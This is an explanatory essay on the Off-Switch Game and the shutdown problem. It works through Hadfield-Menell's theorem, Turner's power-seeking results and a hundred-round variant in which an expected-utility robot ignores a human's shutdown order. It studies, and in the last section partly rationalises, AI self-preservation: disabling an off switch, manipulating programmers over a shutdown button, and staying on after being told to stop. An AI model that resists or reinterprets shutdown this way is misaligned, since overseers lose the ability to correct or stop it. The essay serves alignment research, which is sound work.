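# The Off-Switch Game over one round and over many: when being shut down costs an agent something

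## The shutdown problem and the original Off-Switch Game

The Off-Switch Game is a mathematical model of a machine, a person and a switch. The machine can act at once, turn itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and let her stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the model to show that a machine working on the person's behalf, but unsure what she wants, does best on average by letting her stop it. The published version (2017) appeared in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The game ends after one decision, but most machines that anyone would want to switch off make many decisions in a row. Whether the result holds for them depends a good deal on how one adds further rounds to the model.

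### Why a machine might resist shutdown

The Off-Switch Game is a response to an argument by Omohundro (2007). In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates self-protection with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. Even if the robot has no fear of death or built-in wish to survive, a plan that keeps it plugged in scores higher on the goal its designers gave it than a plan that lets someone unplug it, because an unplugged robot wins no more games.

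Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the four researchers behind the Off-Switch Game, put the problem more briefly: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Future of Life Institute slides, 2019). In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* he explained that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because being switched off would stop it from finishing the errand. The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces his reply in a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others. In that reply, Russell describes a toy decision problem in which the only reward comes from delivering coffee, a human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off. He called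 this a mathematical observation, which is accurate within the toy problem as long as pressing the button carries little or no penalty for the robot.

The claim covers almost every goal, with a few odd exceptions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concedes that a system with the goal of turning itself off would not protect itself, but sets such goals aside as irrelevant to most real systems. Other writers have disputed the wider picture, arguing that cooperation and trade are also useful for nearly any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model partly to settle this dispute. Agents in the model do trade, but only while trade gets them more than force would. Their theorems are about resources, though, and the case for self-preservation still rests mostly on the simple argument about chess or coffee.

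A machine that does not resist being shut down is called *corrigible*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) defined the term broadly in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the problem, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. The Off-Switch Game needs only a narrower sense, in which a corrigible robot leaves the off switch usable and shuts down when told to.

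Soares and colleagues also stated the *shutdown problem*, which is the task of finding a goal that makes an agent obey a shutdown button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise leaves it doing useful work. The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but a reward that is too small or too large encourages manipulation. Suppose an agent expects 10 if nobody presses the button, there is a one-in-two chance of a press, and the reward for obeying is 4. If the agent behaves normally, it expects 7. If it can give up 1 unit of its work to persuade the programmers not to press the button, and so cut the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it has an incentive to do so. If the reward for shutdown rises to 16, the agent instead has an incentive to cause a press. It now expects 13 if it behaves normally, and 15.3 if it spends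 1 unit on alarming the programmers until the chance of a press reaches nine in ten. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives and leaves the agent indifferent to the button.

Indifference to shutdown is a weak safeguard because it gives a robot no positive reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for such a reason in the robot's uncertainty about its own goal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists this as one of four approaches to corrigibility. The other three are making the agent indifferent, keeping it from learning that shutdown is possible, and giving it a preference for being off.

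### Utility, belief and the assistance game

In decision theory, a *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an uncertain outcome is the average of the possible numbers, each weighted by its probability. For example, a gamble that yields either +10 or −2, each with probability 0.5, has an expected utility of 4. A *belief*, in this literature, is a set of probabilities over the things the agent does not know. Saying that the robot expects 4 from a move means that the move's calculated expected utility is 4, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the robot.

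In the chess and coffee examples, the designers write the utility function into the machine, and the machine treats it as settled. An *assistance game* drops that assumption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which is how much the result is worth to the human. The human knows what determines that payoff and the robot does not, but both know how likely each possibility was at the start. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and receive the payoff.

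Under the shared payoff, the robot tries to satisfy the human's desires rather than copy them. If it watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn that coffee is good *for her* and have a cup ready. Both players do better when the robot knows more, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody wrote teaching or learning into their goals.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on helpers that must infer a hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell's group called its own version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell described CIRL to the podcast host Daniel Filan as the simplest base case of an assistance game, and the Off-Switch Game as one example of it. Recent work keeps the same core. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and the robot take turns, only the human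 observes the objective, and the robot sees her action before choosing its own.

### The rules of the game

The Off-Switch Game reduces the shutdown problem to one proposed action. Let U be what the action is worth to the human if it goes ahead. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options.

It can *bypass* her, which means carrying out the action without giving her a chance to stop it, whether by disabling the switch or in some other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can *defer*, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to either press the off switch or let the action go ahead. Both players receive the same payoffs, which are listed below.

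| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Bypass | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice matters only in the top row, because in the other two the robot has already settled the outcome. Shutdown has a value of 0 by convention, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than having the robot off.

Once the robot has deferred and the human has pressed the switch, the robot stops and cannot ignore her. Its only chance to escape the switch comes at the start. Giving the robot this choice can look strange, since people don't normally need a machine's permission to turn it off. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell about this, and he answered that the aim was to measure a system's incentive to get around oversight, which is only possible if the model includes a way to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete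 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models evasion more explicitly. It starts from a general assistance game, attaches a shutdown instruction to each action, and gives the robot separate moves for blocking its own shutdown and for causing it.

In the model, the human cannot simply tell the robot what U is, because she cannot write her utility function down correctly, although she can recognise a good or bad proposal when she sees one. She may also know facts about the world that the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, without a key fact, even a robot with a perfect copy of her utility function could choose an action she knows to be disastrous.

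### Theorem 1

The robot's *incentive to defer*, written Δ, is the expected payoff of deferring minus the expected payoff of the better of its two alternatives, which are bypassing the human and switching itself off. The robot does best to defer when Δ is positive and to take the better alternative when Δ is negative.

The theorem applies to a rational human, who lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. For such a human, Δ is never below zero, whatever the robot believes, and it is above zero if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful.

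The proof compares the robot's three options by their expected value under its belief, written E[·]. Bypassing gives E[U], and switching off gives 0. If the robot defers, the human allows a good action, for a payoff of U, and stops a harmful one, for a payoff of 0. The payoff is therefore the larger of U and 0, so deferring gives E[max(U, 0)].

For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging preserves both comparisons, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. Hence

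Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0.

Compared with bypassing the human, deferring changes the outcome only when U is negative. Its expected gain is the harm the human prevents, which is the probability that the action is harmful times the average size of the harm. Compared with switching off, deferring changes the outcome only when U is positive, and it gains the expected benefit that shutdown would have lost. Δ is the smaller of these two gains. If the robot believes the action could be either good or harmful, both gains are positive, and so is Δ.

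A robot that switched itself off whenever it was in doubt would be safe but useless. Slides by Hadfield-Menell, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe the goal as an agent that lets the human turn it off but otherwise keeps itself on. Under the theorem's assumptions, an uncertain robot meets that description because it does better by deferring to the human than by switching itself off or bypassing the human.

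Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Someone choosing between two options cannot expect to lose by first looking at a relevant fact at no cost, because she can use it to make a better choice or ignore it and choose as she would have anyway. In the Off-Switch Game, the free information is the human's reply, which reveals whether U is positive or negative. The robot needs only the sign of U to choose well between acting and stopping.

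The robot cannot disregard a binding switch the way a person can disregard free information. This makes no difference if the human is rational, because her press produces the result the robot would have chosen had it known the sign of U. If the human makes mistakes, the robot may have to accept a worse outcome than the one it would have picked, so Δ is no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative.

### An example with numbers

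Suppose a household robot is about to clear a pile of papers off a desk. Clearing them away is worth +4 to the owner if they are rubbish and −3 if she still needs them. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the papers being rubbish and 0.4 to her needing them.

| Robot's move | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | She needs them (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | +4 | −3 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
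| Defer | +4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Bypassing yields 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Deferring yields 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because the owner stops the robot whenever its action would do her 3 units of harm. Bypassing is the best alternative to deferring, so Δ is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Comparing the gains from deferring gives the same result. Deferring avoids an expected harm of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 compared with bypassing and keeps an expected benefit of 2.4 compared with shutdown, and Δ is the smaller of the two.

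The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more certain either way. If the probability of rubbish rises to 0.9, bypassing earns 3.3 and deferring 3.6, so Δ falls to 0.3. At a probability of 0.2, bypassing would leave the owner 1.6 worse off on average, so the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, and Δ is 0.8. The incentive peaks at about 1.71, when the probability is 3/7 and bypassing and switching off have the same expected payoff.

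Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a bell-shaped belief about U. Δ grows as the belief spreads out and shrinks as its average moves away from zero. For a belief centred on 1, Δ is about 0.76 when the standard deviation is 3 and about 0.08 when it is 1. Designers cannot exploit this by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what the human wants proposes poor actions.

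### A robot that is certain

If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, bypassing the owner earns 4 and so does deferring, because she will say yes. If it is certain that she needs them, switching itself off earns 0 and so does deferring, because she will say no. In both cases Δ is zero, so the robot neither gains nor loses by deferring, and the slightest further consideration can tip the choice. This is the same fragile indifference as in the balanced shutdown button.

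Corollary 1 of the paper shows that deferring is a best move for this robot, which is certain, only if the human is rational. Suppose the owner would wrongly stop the robot one time in twenty when the papers are rubbish. Deferring then earns 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 against 4 for bypassing, so Δ is −0.2. Because the robot is already certain, the human's reply can only add error. A conventional machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee or winning at chess, is in the same position, and it has a reason to disable its switch if there is any chance of the human stopping it by mistake. An uncertain robot can tolerate some error because it also benefits from the owner's good decisions.

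*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly says that the result requires the agent to have well-calibrated uncertainty and to treat human interventions as reasonably rational signals, and that an overconfident agent or an irrational human weakens it.

Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper doubt before the Off-Switch Game appeared. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and leave it uncertain what produces satisfaction, expecting that they can voice their displeasure if something goes wrong. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the means, but it does not question the programmers' mistaken method for finding out what is good. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it assumes that the robot has a belief about the human's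 real utility and treats her pressing the off switch as decisive evidence about that utility. An agent that measures satisfaction by its own instruments can be uncertain about a great deal and still learn nothing from the press. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a key assumption of the earlier paper's model is that the agent cannot acquire more information about utility.

### A switch pressed at random

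The robot has a reason to defer only because the owner's presses are linked to harm. In the example, she presses the switch 40 per cent of the time. Suppose a faulty power supply takes her place and also cuts out 40 per cent of the time, but regardless of what is on the desk. If the robot waits, it gets to act in 60 per cent of cases, and those cases are no better than average. Waiting therefore earns 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, while bypassing the supply earns 1.2. Δ falls from +1.2 to −0.48, although shutdown is just as frequent.

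The same holds for any belief and any rate of failure. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, unconnected to U, waiting has expected value p × E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so it never exceeds the better of switching off and bypassing. At best it ties, for instance when p is 1 or E[U] is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give lightning as an example of such a random shutdown. A robot has good reason to protect itself from lightning, and a designer who models the human as part of the environment, with a fixed chance of pressing the switch, gives the robot the same reason to protect itself from the human.

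## Why shutdown costs nothing in a single round

The payoff of 0 for shutdown in the Off-Switch Game covers two quantities. One is the direct payoff of having the robot off for the present round, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set to 0 by convention. The other is the *opportunity cost* of shutdown, the value of whatever the robot would have done later had it stayed on. The opportunity cost is 0 because the game ends after one decision, whatever the robot does.

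### What a running robot keeps

A robot that stays on can watch what the human does next, learn what she wants, and act on what it has learned. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) give these as a robot's reasons not to shut down, and point out that the original game avoids them by lasting one round. A robot left on in that game has no further rounds in which to observe, learn or act.

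In these games, observing and learning raise the payoff only if the robot still has a decision to make. Suppose the owner stops the household robot from clearing her desk, and the robot could infer from this that she likes to keep handwritten notes. In a one-round game the inference is useless because the robot will never clear another desk. In a game with more rounds, a robot that stays on can use it to leave handwritten notes alone tomorrow.

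Freedman and Gleave add a move to the original game, the *no-op*, in which the robot does nothing for a round but stays switched on. In a one-round game, this is equivalent to shutdown, because both moves earn 0 and the game then ends. If there is a second round, the moves differ, because only a robot that chose the no-op can still act in it.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) states the same assumption formally. In its model, an AI agent chooses at each of many steps whether to act alone or ask for oversight. The model reduces to the Off-Switch Game if the first decision leads to one of two states, one where the agent has acted and one where it is off, and if the agent can't leave either state or receive any later reward there. A robot that has bypassed its owner then earns no later reward, just like one she has switched off. Only the moves and their consequences match, because in the larger model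 the agent's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, and it need not be uncertain about what the human wants.

### Future value

Let V, the *future value*, be the total payoff the robot expects from later rounds if it stays on and plays them as well as it can. A robot that stays on expects the present round's payoff plus V, while one that switches itself off gets 0 now and afterwards. V is therefore also the opportunity cost of shutdown. Since the payoffs in an assistance game are the human's, V measures what the robot's later work is worth to her, and she loses it too if the robot shuts down.

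Economists call a closely related quantity the *continuation value*, and use it to study when a firm should leave a market or a worker should take a job. Ma and Stachurski (2017), in *Optimal Timing of Decisions*, describe an agent that can either stop and collect an exit payoff, or continue, collect a payoff for the current period, and choose again in the next. In one of their examples, an unemployed worker can permanently accept the offered wage, or reject it, draw unemployment compensation and reconsider next period. For the robot, switching off is the exit, with a payoff of 0, and a no-op corresponds to waiting. Ma and Stachurski include the waiting period's payoff in the continuation value, so theirs equals V when that payoff is 0.

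If idling earns 0, V is never below 0, because the robot's best plan for the later rounds is at least as good as idling through all of them. Staying on is therefore never worse than switching off, and it is strictly better if any plan for the later rounds has a positive expected payoff. This is a weak requirement. With a rational human, proposing an action and waiting earns E[max(U, 0)], which is above 0 if the robot gives any probability to the action being good. The same expected payoff that makes deferring attractive in one round also gives the robot a reason to stay on for the next.

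The following figures illustrate the size of V and come from none of the papers. Suppose every later round brings a new desk and is worth 2.4, the amount that deferring earned in the earlier example, and that a refusal in those rounds cancels the job without ending the robot's run. With one round in all, shutdown now forgoes 0. With ten rounds, it forgoes 9 × 2.4 = 21.6. If the rounds never end but each counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.9), it forgoes 2.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2.4 × 9, which is also 21.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later rounds count for 99 present ones and V is 237.6. With a factor of 0.5, they count for one and V is 2.4. These figures also assume that shutdown is permanent. If the owner restarted the robot after it had missed two of the nine later rounds in the ten-round game, she would lose only 4.8.

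The table applies these numbers to a day when the owner needs the papers on her desk, so clearing them away does 3 units of harm.

| Robot's move today | Only round | First of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the papers | −3 | −3 + 21.6 = 18.6 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 + 21.6 = 21.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

When there is only one round, idling and shutdown tie for the best option. In the first of ten rounds, shutdown is the worst option, well below an action that harms the owner, and the robot does best to leave the papers alone and stay on. Freedman and Gleave use the gap between idling and shutdown in a hundred-round game where the robot ignores an order to switch off.

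### When running has a cost

Real machines use electricity and need maintenance even when idle. Suppose running the robot costs c per round, whether or not it does anything useful, and the robot can switch itself off at the start of any round before incurring that round's cost. V still cannot fall below 0, because a robot that is still on at the start of the next round can switch itself off then. But idling is now worth V − c and shutdown is worth 0, so idling is better only if V is greater than c.

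In the ten-round example, a cost of 1 reduces the value of each later round from 2.4 to 1.4. V is then 12.6, and idling today is worth 11.6, so the robot still has a strong reason to stay on. With a cost of 3, each later round would lose 0.6 even if the robot deferred as usual, so the best plan for tomorrow is to switch off, and V is 0. Deferring today would lose 0.6 and idling today would lose 3, so the robot does best to switch itself off at once. If it could not switch itself off later and had to run to the end, V would be 9 × −0.6 = −5.4.

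A running cost can therefore make a robot willing to shut down, but for a reason unrelated to the human's judgement. The robot in the last example would switch itself off even when the owner was about to approve its proposal.

### Where the zero sits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign the off outcome a payoff of 0 "without loss of generality". This is correct for a single round, because adding the same number to every outcome's payoff doesn't change how the moves compare. If clearing the desk were worth 9 and having the robot off were worth 5, the robot would face the same decision as with 4 and 0. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues study a version in which each player may see only part of the situation and the payoff of the off outcome varies with the circumstances. The choice still depends on the difference between the payoffs of acting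 and being off.

Over many rounds, the adjustment is harmless only if it also applies to every round the robot spends switched off. A designer might add 1 to each round's payoff, perhaps to avoid negative numbers or because she likes having the robot around. If the off state stays at 0, the robot gets the extra 1 only for rounds in which it is running. In the ten-round example, this raises V from 21.6 to 30.6. Subtracting 3 from each round's payoff instead has the same effect as the running cost of 3, and the robot switches itself off. Both changes preserve every comparison between two tasks within a round and alter only the comparison with shutdown.

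*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that maximises total reward. For that agent, death has an implicit reward of 0. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If the other rewards are shifted to between −1 and 0, the reward for death stays at 0, so death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. The designer can instead set the reward for death deliberately by adding an explicit death state to the model. A multi-round off-switch game needs the same care, since any payoff for merely being on affects how strongly the robot will favour staying on.

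### What the original authors said about later rounds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as a one-shot decision problem. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another abstract model meant to stand in for many more complicated situations. The complications they mention include interactions over time, deception, physical coercion and larger numbers of humans and machines. They expect their core insight, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to carry over to such cases, but they don't prove it. They leave incentives to defer "in a sequential setting" to future work, and note that a robot with other sources of information about its goal might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

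Seven years after the published version, Garber and colleagues, who again included Russell, still assumed a single time-step. They listed this as a limitation and called the sequential setting "particularly interesting" because it may create new incentives to avoid shutdown.

### Turner's theorems on agents with known rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove theorems about shutdown over many steps, for agents whose rewards are settled in advance, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's environment as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Each state has a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the rewards, and compare how often each choice is optimal.

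The theorems model shutdown as a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave. This state has a reward like any other, and for some reward functions it is the best state to be in. The theorems apply to "most" reward functions in a special sense. For any reward function, we can list all the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states. Most reward functions favour one choice over another if, in every such list, at least as many reassignments favour the first choice as favour the second.

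A small invented example shows why shutdown is usually not the best outcome across the possible ways of assigning rewards. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over an endless run and can settle in the off state or in one of two other states. If the three states have different rewards, the agent does best to settle in the one with the highest. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, two put the highest on the off state and four put it on another state. With nine other states to settle in, the off state would have the highest reward in only one assignment in ten.

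Turner and colleagues use POWER to mean an agent's ability to do well under many reward functions. Roughly, a state's POWER is the best average payoff the agent can get from there onward, averaged over reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward is there. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. Avoiding shutdown counts as power-seeking in this sense.

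The shutdown result requires a finite environment and an agent that follows an optimal policy and maximises average reward, so that a reward in the distant future counts as much as one tomorrow. For the tendency to be strict, the agent must also be able to reach at least two other states in which it could remain for good. Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds at every discount rate, but it requires the options on one side of a choice to contain an exact copy of those on the other, a symmetry they concede is hard to satisfy. The robot with only one round to play corresponds to an agent that gives no weight to the future beyond the next state. For that agent, if the rewards of all states come independently from the same distribution, an action that keeps more options open is no more likely to be optimal.

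The free-idling argument reaches a stronger conclusion than Turner's because it assumes more. V is at least 0 for *every* utility function, since a robot that can idle without losing utility can always match the payoff of being off. In Turner's model, the off state can have a higher reward than any other state the agent can reach, so the conclusion can hold only for most reward functions.

A count of reward functions also does not give the probability that an actual machine will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, and that some reassignments are more likely in practice than others. They conjecture that optimal agents with little discounting would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this step, and that avoiding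 shutdown leads agents to disempower humanity only if they think they must do so to avoid shutdown.

Later work relaxes the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any procedure whose choices can be redirected by changing a parameter, such as its goal, and shows that for most parameter settings these procedures also end up in the larger set of outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a new situation where it can shut down. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, swapping two rewards in states it never visited turns any learned goal that favours shutdown into one that opposes it. If all goals consistent with training are equally likely, shutdown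 becomes less probable as the number of alternatives grows.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. The assumption implies that training has no influence on behaviour in unfamiliar states, whereas current systems carry over much of what they have learned. In his example, an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a serious objection to the result as a forecast about trained systems, but it does not affect Turner's original theorem, which is a count of reward functions and does not depend on which of them training produces.

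None of these theorems includes a human whose press gives the agent information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if an agent in a Markov decision process is uncertain about its rewards and cannot learn more about them, it will behave exactly as if the average reward were the true one. Turner's theorems therefore apply to such an agent despite its uncertainty. The robot in an assistance game can learn from the press, but over many rounds it also has to consider V, and a press may be weak evidence about V. If the human refuses to let it clear one desk, the robot learns a good deal about the papers on that desk and much less about the nine desks to come.

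## A hundred-round game in which the robot can ignore the order

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an AI Alignment Forum post that Gleave describes as mostly Freedman's work, Freedman and Gleave present a game in which the robot's obedience depends on this difference. When the human refuses one action, the robot learns nothing about another, so it has a reason to stay on and ask about the other action even though she has told it to shut off. Freedman and Gleave got this result by changing the Off-Switch Game in several ways at once, not only by adding rounds.

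### The rules

The human and the robot still share a payoff that only the human knows how to calculate. The robot now chooses between two actions, a and b, and the value of each action stays the same every time the robot carries it out. For the household robot, a might be clearing the papers off the desk and b watering the plants.

In each round the robot can switch itself off, do nothing, carry out an action without asking, or propose one. If it makes a proposal, the human answers "go ahead" or "off". Whatever the answer, the robot can then carry out either action, do nothing, or switch itself off. The game ends when the robot is off or a fixed number of rounds has passed. The total payoff is the sum over all rounds, with no discount for later ones.

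The human's "off" is therefore a *shutdown request*, an instruction that the robot can obey or ignore. The original game had a *binding switch*, which stopped the robot once the human pressed it. Freedman and Gleave let the robot choose what to do after the order, to make explicit that the human cannot force it to shut off. They call the robot corrigible if it shuts off when she tells it to.

This standard is stricter than that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose robot only had to propose its action and wait for an answer. In the new game, the robot must also obey the answer. A robot would pass the original test but fail the new one if it asked about every action and never did anything the human had refused, but stayed on after she said "off".

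### Turning a hundred rounds into one choice

To compare the robot's options over many rounds, Freedman and Gleave use *conditional plans*, which specify what the robot will do after each answer the human might give. Deferring in the original game is a short conditional plan in which the robot proposes a, carries it out if she says "go ahead", and switches off if she says "off". A different plan starts with the same proposal but has the robot do nothing when she says "off".

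They first rewrite the one-round game so that the robot chooses among plans instead of single actions. It can start on a plan immediately, or propose the whole plan and let the human respond. A plan's value is its total payoff, averaged over the answers she might give along the way.

They then allow plans to run for many rounds. In one four-round example, the robot asks for feedback in rounds one and three and shuts off if the human tells it to. If she doesn't, it keeps acting until round four, when it shuts itself off anyway. They admit that this plan isn't very clever, since the robot stops working for someone who has just approved of its work. But it is still a valid plan, and one can label it and treat it as a single option. Doing the same for every possible plan turns the whole game into one round with a very long list of options.

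With two actions and two answers, there are 36 different plans for one round and 23,871 for two, even if the robot can propose only single actions. Listing every plan is therefore an impractical way to run a robot, but the conversion is useful because it shows what happens to the original theorem when the game gets longer.

Suppose the robot proposes a plan for all the rounds to a rational human who can work out its value. Theorem 1 then applies to the plan as it did to a single action, so proposing the plan is at least as good for the robot as starting on it without asking or switching off. But the theorem doesn't limit what a plan may contain. The robot could plan to propose a, ignore the human if she says "off", and propose b in the next round. If the robot carries out only actions she has approved, this plan is never worth less than 0 to her, so she would approve it, including the part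 where the robot ignores her order.

### After the first refusal

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, a is worth −1 and b is worth +1. The robot knows neither value. In the first round it proposes a, and the human answers "off". The robot correctly concludes that a would harm her, because a rational human refuses only harmful actions.

If the robot obeys, the game ends with a payoff of 0. If it does nothing for the rest of the round, it can propose b in the second round, hear "go ahead", and carry out b in each of the 99 rounds that remain, for a total payoff of 99. Freedman and Gleave conclude that the best robot does nothing, stays on and asks about b.

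The robot cannot count on the full 99, because when the human refuses a, the robot does not know whether b is good. Let q be the robot's probability that b is worth +1, and suppose that b is otherwise worth −1. If the values of a and b are unrelated, learning that a is bad does not change q. The table compares three responses.

| Robot's response to "off" | b is worth +1 (probability q) | b is worth −1 (probability 1 − q) | Expected payoff |
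|---|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing, then propose b | 99 | 0 | 99q |
| Carry out a anyway, then propose b | 98 | −1 | 99q − 1 |

Staying on cannot lower the robot's payoff here. If b is also harmful, the human refuses it and the robot earns nothing that round, just as it would if switched off. Any positive q is therefore enough to keep the robot running. When q is 0.001, staying on has an expected payoff of 0.099, against 0 for obeying. The robot needs q to be above some positive minimum only when idling or asking for feedback reduces its payoff.

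The incentive to ignore the order depends on how many rounds are left. A refusal of a in round t leaves 100 − t rounds, so staying on to ask about b is worth (100 − t)q. If q is one half, that is 49.5 after the first round, 25 after the fiftieth, and 0 after the last. In the last round, the robot loses nothing by obeying because no rounds remain.

It also depends on how many other things the robot could do. If there are ten untried actions instead of one, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being worth +1, the robot can propose a new one each round until the human approves, and staying on is worth about 62. If none of the ten is any good, she has to refuse eleven proposals in a row, counting the original one, before the robot runs out. Freedman and Gleave state the general result that a robot that maximises expected utility won't shut off, even if the human tells it to, as long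 as there are other candidate actions to propose.

### Which change is responsible

The new game has more rounds, a second action and an order the robot can ignore. Changing one of these at a time shows how much each contributes. In every row of the next table, the human has just answered "off" to action a, and the robot can ignore her.

| Rounds in the game | Untried action b | Robot's best response |
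|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Switch off or do nothing |
| 1 | Harmful on average | Switch off or do nothing |
| 1 | Good on average | Carry out b without asking |
| 100 | None | Switch off or do nothing |
| 100 | Possibly good | Stay on |

Letting the robot ignore the order makes no difference in a one-round game with one action, a. The human's refusal shows that a is harmful, so the robot can do no better than switch off. Adding 99 rounds makes no difference either if a is still the only action and its value never changes, because the robot has no use for the extra time. The untried action gives the robot a reason to stay on, as each day's new desk did in the earlier example. The robot ignores the order when it can and when it may still gain something in later rounds.

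The third row shows that the robot can disobey even in a single round. If it thinks b is good on average, it can respond to "off" by watering the plants at once. Freedman and Gleave set this case aside by assuming that a robot in the one-round game has no prior information about b. Further rounds make the problem much more common. The robot can then ask before acting, so it only needs to think that b might be good, not that it probably is.

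If the switch were binding, the robot would have no choice once the human said "off", so an incentive to avoid shutdown could affect only what it did before then.

### Why the human gains when the robot ignores her

The 99 units are what 99 rounds of watered plants are worth *to the person*, so the payoffs do not support reading this result as a conflict between her wish to turn the machine off and the machine's preference to keep running.

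She says "off" because her only other option, "go ahead", would get her papers cleared away. She has to use the same word whether she has no further use for the robot or just wants it to leave the desk alone. A robot that takes "off" to mean "not a" gains her 99 if b is good and loses her nothing if b is bad, while one that takes the word literally gains her 0 either way. The two players would therefore choose "not a" if they could agree on a meaning before the game.

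If the robot always obeyed, she would have to either say "off" and give up the 99, or approve an action that harms her and hope the robot would ask about b next. Approving might be a poor gamble, because the robot could reasonably take it as evidence that a is good and keep clearing her desk for the rest of the game.

The robot fails Freedman and Gleave's test because it stays on after an order to shut off, and they call this behaviour incorrigible. But its incentive to stay on comes from the vocabulary. The robot follows the human's judgement about every action she has ruled on, and it departs from her literal instruction because that instruction is a bad guide to what she wants.

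The failure looks more harmless in this game than it would elsewhere. An idle robot and a robot that is off both earn 0, so the human never has a reason to prefer shutdown to idling. Outside the game, people often do have a reason. The machine may be overheating, or they may have found an error in its software and not want it running at all while they fix it.

Suppose that a fault makes the robot harmful while it is on, and that only the human can see the fault. She says "off" when the robot proposes a. Because she can give only two answers, the robot cannot tell whether she objects to a or to its being on. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the fault and, if there is no fault, thinks b is equally likely to be good or bad. Staying on for one more round to ask about b then has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.5 × 99 = 44.55. Obeying would be the better choice only if the fault did more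 than 445.5 units of damage in that round. Below that threshold, the robot ignores a correct order because "off" more often means that she objects only to a.

In this version, the robot's failure to obey does harm, and the cause is still the human's limited vocabulary. The robot would switch off at once if it knew about the fault, but the human has no word to tell it.

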